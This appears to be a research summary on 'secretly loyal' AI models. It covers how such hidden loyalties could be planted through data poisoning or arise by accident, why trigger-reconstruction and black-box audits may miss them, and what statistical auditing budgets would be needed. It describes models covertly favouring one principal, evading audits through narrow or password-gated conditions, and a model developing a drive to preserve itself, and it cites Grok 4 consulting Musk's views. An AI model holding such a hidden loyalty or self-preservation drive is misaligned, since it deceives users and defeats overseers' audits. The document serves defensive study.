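In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Kwon argues that trigger reconstruction is not enough. Neural Cleanse looks for a shortcut from one input pattern to one output, and a model that decides case by case whether to help an actor may not have one. Kwon suggests looking for signs that a model represents one actor's interests as special, or that it considers helping that actor even when it decides against it. Such deliberation could leave traces in the activations even when the output is normal, whereas an ordinary backdoor would not leave such traces while dormant. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for a broad loyalty.

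Kwon also expects a general loyalty to require more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which would give data filters a better chance of catching it. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a language model already contains information about who the major political actors are, what they want and how a secret supporter would behave. Kwon accepted this but replied that getting a model to pursue a goal reliably in new situations is a different task from teaching it what the goal involves. Experiments are needed to determine how much data it takes.

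Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, gives five reasons why planted loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment:

- Defenders might be able to repeat the attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves.
- The attacker would probably have to give instructions to an AI research system, and a company can monitor what people ask it to do.
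- One attacker is unlikely to reach every company, so models from different companies can check each other. A flaw in standard training methods could affect all of them.
- Catching the attacker helps to prevent the next attempt.
- Inspectors can list the likely principals, but not every strange goal that a model might develop.

Some of these advantages are fragile. Banerjee calls the first advantage a weak claim and thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would undermine the third. The fourth works poorly against a foreign government, which is hard to prosecute or shut out.

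The last reason is the most useful to an inspector. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, and between 500 and 2,000 more if the list includes all technical staff with access to training. If a model shows no favouritism towards a given principal in 300 conversations, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it favours that principal in fewer than 1% of similar conversations. Testing 2,000 principals this way would take 600,000 conversations, which is feasible to automate. But Kwon points out that recognising favouritism is much harder than checking whether a trigger changes an output, and the bound does not cover a loyalty that needs a password. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits did poorly against loyalties with narrow conditions.

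The difficulty of controlling what a model learns could also hinder attackers. Someone who tries to make a model loyal to one politician might get a model that favours authoritarian governments in general, which would be easier to notice. An attacker could even hand power to a model that turned out to have some other goal, and both attacker and defender would lose. Banerjee mentions this difficulty but notes that the loyalties researchers have planted so far have mostly behaved as intended.

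A loyalty could also arise without an attacker. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates where a hidden motive came from and what it is:

| | Loyalty to a principal | Another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An employee tampers with training data to make the model loyal to them. | An extremist poisons training data to spread an ideology. |
| Accidental | A badly designed reward makes the model loyal to the chief executive. | The model develops a drive to preserve itself. |

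Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be a mild example of an accidental loyalty. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be harder to recognize, because a model's suspicious preference for the chief executive will no longer prove that anyone tampered with it. The company would still need to know the cause. If an attacker planted the loyalty, the company can shut the attacker out and retrain with more confidence, but if its normal training produced the loyalty, retraining the same way may bring it back.
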